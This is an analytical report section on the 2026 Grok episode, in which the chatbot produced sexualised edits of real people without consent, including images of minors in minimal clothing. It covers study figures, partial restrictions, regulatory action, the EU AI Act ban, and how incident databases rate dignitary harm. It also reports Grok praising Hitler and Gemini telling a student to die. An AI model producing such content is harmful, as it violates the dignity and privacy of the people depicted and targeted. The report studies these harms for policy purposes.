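Fontana and colleagues published the most careful study in November 2026. They sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok and had an AI model flag likely sexual edits of real people in the conversations that produced an image. One person checked all 2,643 flagged conversations and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of those that produced an image. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding those cases lowers the share to 2.94%.

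The share of about two thirds of Grok's images and the later 3% figure are not comparable, so they don't show how much xAI's restrictions reduced the problem. The first counts swimwear on anyone, while the second counts only explicit requests about a real person that Grok fulfilled. The later sample also excludes 1,436 conversations whose images had disappeared, perhaps because moderators had removed them. Its most reliable result is that the abuse continued every day for five weeks after the outcry, peaking slightly above 6%.

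Most requests asked for gradual changes to an ordinary photo. About 60% asked for more revealing clothes, 54% for a sexualised outfit and 42% for the removal of clothing or more nudity. These figures overlap because many conversations included several kinds of request. Others asked to change the person's pose, make fabric see-through or enlarge a body part. About 86% of the conversations targeted a single person, and 81% of the targets looked feminine. The model classed 23% of targets as private individuals, but it identified people's public roles correctly only about half the time.

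Of the 839 users involved in the abuse, the 170 who made more than one request accounted for 56% of the cases in the sample, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth. Suspending those nine users would have prevented many of these cases, at least until they opened new accounts.

### What xAI and governments did

On January 2, Grok posted that lapses in safeguards had let it make images of minors in minimal clothing. According to Fox News, a user had prompted it to write its apology. A week later, xAI limited some image tools to paying subscribers, which critics described as charging for the abuse. By mid-January, according to Futurism's timeline, X had said that it would stop edits that put real people in revealing clothes, and that X and xAI would block the generation of such images where they are illegal. The second measure depended on local law rather than on whether the person pictured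 had consented.

The restrictions only partly worked. The Washington Post found that the separate Grok app still undressed women, and in early February Reuters found Grok still sexualising people without their consent, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026).

Governments responded quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia suspended access to Grok in January and restored it within weeks. California's attorney general and Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened investigations, and the European Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By April, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Deepfake Scandal Prompts International Investigations and Regulatory Action* (2026), Britain, Ireland, France and the EU had all taken some action against xAI, and courts had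 issued orders. Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue, and the Commission up to 6%. Victims have also sued xAI.

No authority waited for evidence that anyone had lost money or fallen ill. This is the best evidence in the record that governments can treat a mass dignitary harm as urgent, but dignitary harm may not have been the only reason they acted quickly. Sexual images of children are illegal almost everywhere, and many early reports were about them. If the 3 million estimate is right, such images made up less than 1% of the total, but officials might have acted more slowly if every victim had been an adult.

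### How the databases ranked it

The page on Incident 1329 shows the MIT tracker's labels but no severity number, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes its ratings through an interactive view. In Gomez and colleagues' test of an MIT scale, described earlier, the Grok episode reached level 3 in several categories and level 4 in none.

The tracker's classifier put the episode under "exposure to toxic content", although the taxonomy lists sexual imagery under fraud and scams. A researcher who followed the taxonomy and looked under fraud and scams would therefore not find the best-known case of sexual deepfakes. The database's editors list X users, the general public, privacy, "epistemic integrity" and two named women among those harmed. They don't list women as a group, although they do in the separate entry on Renée Good.

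The OECD's monitor recorded the harm itself better. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Harmful Sexualized Deepfake Images, Triggers International Investigations* (2026) lists human rights, psychological and reputational harm, none of which requires a material consequence. Its severity field reads "AI incident". It is unclear whether the OECD's higher grade, "serious AI incident", was considered, because the field may show only that some harm occurred.

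#### Two rankings from the same data

The tracker's overall figures don't support a simple claim that it rates dignitary harms lowest. Giudici and colleagues analysed 1,498 incidents from its June 2026 data, measuring how far the ratings in each category lean towards the severe end without assuming that the levels are equally spaced. For harms directly associated with an incident, malicious content scored highest (0.359), followed by civil rights (0.316), privacy (0.311) and financial harm (0.306). Physical harm scored 0.273.

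This measure mixes severity with frequency, though, because the low ratings include incidents with no harm of that type. For direct financial harm, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents had a rating of 1. Malicious content may rank highest partly because so many incidents involve it.

The second measure of Giudici and colleagues, which produced the ranking of priorities mentioned at the start of this report, puts environmental harm first and malicious content last. The measure is high when ratings are spread unevenly over the levels, and nearly all environmental ratings are at the bottom. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found only one incident with direct environmental damage above "negligible". Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value doesn't by itself mean greater severity. A ministry that overlooked the warning could direct its money to a harm that hardly appears in the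 data, and away from the category that covers most sexual deepfakes.

### From a label to a ban

The EU made the largest legal change. The AI Act of 2024 had treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of deception. Its Article 50 requires providers to mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, and requires people who use AI professionally to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. Labeling is a weak remedy for sexual deepfakes, since Kugler and Pace found that it made no difference to how wrong people thought they were.

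The 2026 amendment moved certain systems into Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices, alongside things like social scoring. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The new bans took effect on December 2, 2026. Recital 12 of the European Union's official text explains who breaks the rule on intimate images of people who haven't consented:

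- a provider that puts a system on the market intending it to make such images
- a provider whose system foreseeably and reproducibly makes them, if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards
- a deployer that uses any system for the purpose of making them

The second condition fits Grok best. Safeguards can include training a model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports, and they must address foreseeable attempts to get around them. The provider must take measures that are reasonable for that system to correct misuse it observes or learns about. Expectations may therefore differ between an open model that anyone can download and a chatbot that its company controls.

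Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". The ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. It doesn't cover cartoons or partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts. It also doesn't cover edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more of the person nor change the sexual act shown.

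These limits leave out many of the pictures that caused the scandal. An ordinary bikini or a bunny suit doesn't reveal the listed body parts, though a very small bikini might. A breach therefore requires both a lack of consent and a certain degree of exposure. Legislators may have included the exposure requirement to protect virtual try-on apps, which recital 12 mentions as acceptable where intimate parts stay covered.

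The ban doesn't depend on the number of victims or on evidence of distress, so a tool that reliably undresses one woman can breach it. But it doesn't apply to the man in Case A, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Whether he has committed a crime depends on national law.

### What moved the legislators

Recital 11's first reason for the ban is the kind of harm involved. It says that such material "constitutes sexual violence and abuse against individuals, in particular women". It names dignity, autonomy, integrity and private life, and mentions "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms". It also says that the systems "enable abuse at scale" and that their spread created an urgent need for a ban.

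The harm alone doesn't explain the timing of the EU's ban on nudification apps. These apps were already common when the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and they violated women just as much then. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the Act didn't include a ban. After the Grok episode, Parliament adopted amendments in March 2026, negotiators agreed on the ban in May, and the final vote was on June 16, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Scale and publicity had changed, and they are difficult to separate because the scale was a large part of the news.

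Newswav's *EU agrees to ban AI tools for non-consensual sexualized deepfakes* reports that Michael McNamara, an Irish member who helped lead the negotiations, described a "systemic harm being industrialised by AI" that overwhelmingly affects women and girls, while Marilena Raouna, the deputy European affairs minister of Cyprus, stressed the protection of children. Neither the recitals nor these remarks give a number of victims, so they do not show that the ban followed from a severity score.

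The simplification bill also happened to be before Parliament when the scandal broke, so supporters could add a ban to a text that governments already wanted to pass. Without that bill, a law might have taken years, even with the same harm and headlines.

The ban shows that the EU's legislators considered a dignitary harm serious enough for the AI Act's strictest category even if no material loss follows. It also isn't a severity ranking, since the Act allows AI in medical devices, where an error can kill a patient but the benefits are large.

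### Beyond sexual images

Institutions that take dignitary harm in general seriously would respond in the same way when no sexual image is involved. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and endorsed Holocaust-like violence in a series of posts. The AI Incident Database has 34 reports on that incident and 29 on the sexual images, so press attention was similar by this rough measure. X deleted some of the posts, and xAI announced new content filters.

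The posts demeaned Jews as a group. When legislators reopened Article 5 the next year, they added bans on systems that produce sexual images of adults who haven't consented or child sexual abuse material, but not on systems that produce racist abuse. They may have had good reasons. Hate speech laws already cover some of this speech, a ban on degrading output would be much harder to define, and nobody's consent can settle whether a statement about a group is acceptable. There were also far fewer posts than sexual images. Still, the comparison suggests that publicity alone doesn't lead to a ban.

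In 2015, Google Photos tagged pictures of two Black people as gorillas. Google apologised and stopped the app from using the label. The episode became a standard example in writing on AI bias, but the EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices doesn't include degrading labels.

A third case, like most deepfakes, involves one identifiable victim. At a school near Baltimore in 2025, a weapons detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* coded this as a loss of rights and freedoms instead of physical harm because he had no bodily injury. Read literally, the Delphi rubric gives the incident a 1, its lowest level, for both physical harm and human rights. The 2022 assurance framework would rate the gravity of his treatment at least 2 out of 4, because it degraded him at least temporarily.

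These three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that Grok drew a strong response because it involved sexual violation, especially of women and children, and that a severity scale built around that episode could still neglect other humiliations.

### What the incident data measure

Most AI incident data begin with news reports. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that a count can rise because journalists report more of the harm, more people use the systems, or each use does more harm. Press-based databases also favour dramatic events reported in English over slow or diffuse ones. Under the framework, analysts compare how fast harm and exposure grow, and are advised to give no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. The counts of Grok's images, taken at face value,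 span a wider range than that.

The databases also count incidents differently. The OECD's monitor has at least seven entries on the Grok episode, while the AI Incident Database has one main entry and a separate one for Renée Good. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 108 incidents from November to January, and begins the review of trends with deepfake fraud. Because a single incident ID can cover millions of images, a chart of incidents per month would barely show the Grok episode.

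*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* drew 1,143 of its 1,331 incidents involving children from the OECD's monitor. The paper removed duplicates, but the monitor tends to split one story into several incidents, which makes this harder. The 475 incidents coded under representation and dignity are 39% of those with an individual harm code. Each incident got only one such code, so sexual fakes of classmates at a Spanish school count as a dignity harm even if the girls were also distressed. The 39% figure shows that dignity harms are common in news about children, but it doesn't measure their severity.

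#### Company filings

Company filings offer another way to measure attention, because American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched AI incidents with these filings and found 1,901 incidents for which the companies involved had filed reports both before and after. In half of them, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before nor after the incident. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves.

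The study found that filings covered the types of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to social systems, such as damage to democracy or to the supply of information. Dignitary harms fall into other categories, so this gap doesn't compare them with material harms. Filings disclosed some of the discrimination and privacy risks.

Allmendinger and colleagues explain that a company has to disclose what a reasonable investor would care about, so harm to a stranger counts only when it might cost the company money through a lawsuit, a fine or lost customers. If a victim can't sue, the risk to her may never appear in the company's filings. Even when a company does disclose a risk, the disclosure can be too general to tell readers much. The study counted a 2024 incident in which Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die as covered because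 Alphabet's filings mentioned that general type of risk. Almost half of the valid matches rested on a broad sentence about a company's AI as a whole.

The Grok episode is almost certainly not among the 1,901, since xAI was privately held in January 2026 and published no such filings. A study that relies on these filings can therefore miss the largest dignitary incident on record.

#### The European Parliament audit

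In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs, rather than relying on the press or on complaints. The search, in late September 2026, found 50 members "depicted in or associated with" such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's women members.

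"Associated with" covers a lot. For eight members, all women, manipulated sexual images were online, which is nearer to one in 35 women members. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudification app next to their portrait or biography. The remaining findings were forum requests, named pages and leftover search results, some of which may never have led to an image. (A member could fall into several groups.)

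The smaller number still matters because the audit found the images without relying on victims to discover them, which incident databases can rarely do. The gateway pages are also hard to score on any of the scales in this report. A page that invites visitors to undress a named politician may demean her before anyone makes a picture, but there is no image to count, and perhaps no one has used the link.

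The audit also shows that the harm can continue after a site is shut down. Authorities seized CFAKE, a site for fake celebrity pornography, in June 2026, but nearly four months later Google still returned results from it for the names of ten members. The images were gone, but anyone who searched for those politicians on the site could still learn that it had listed them.
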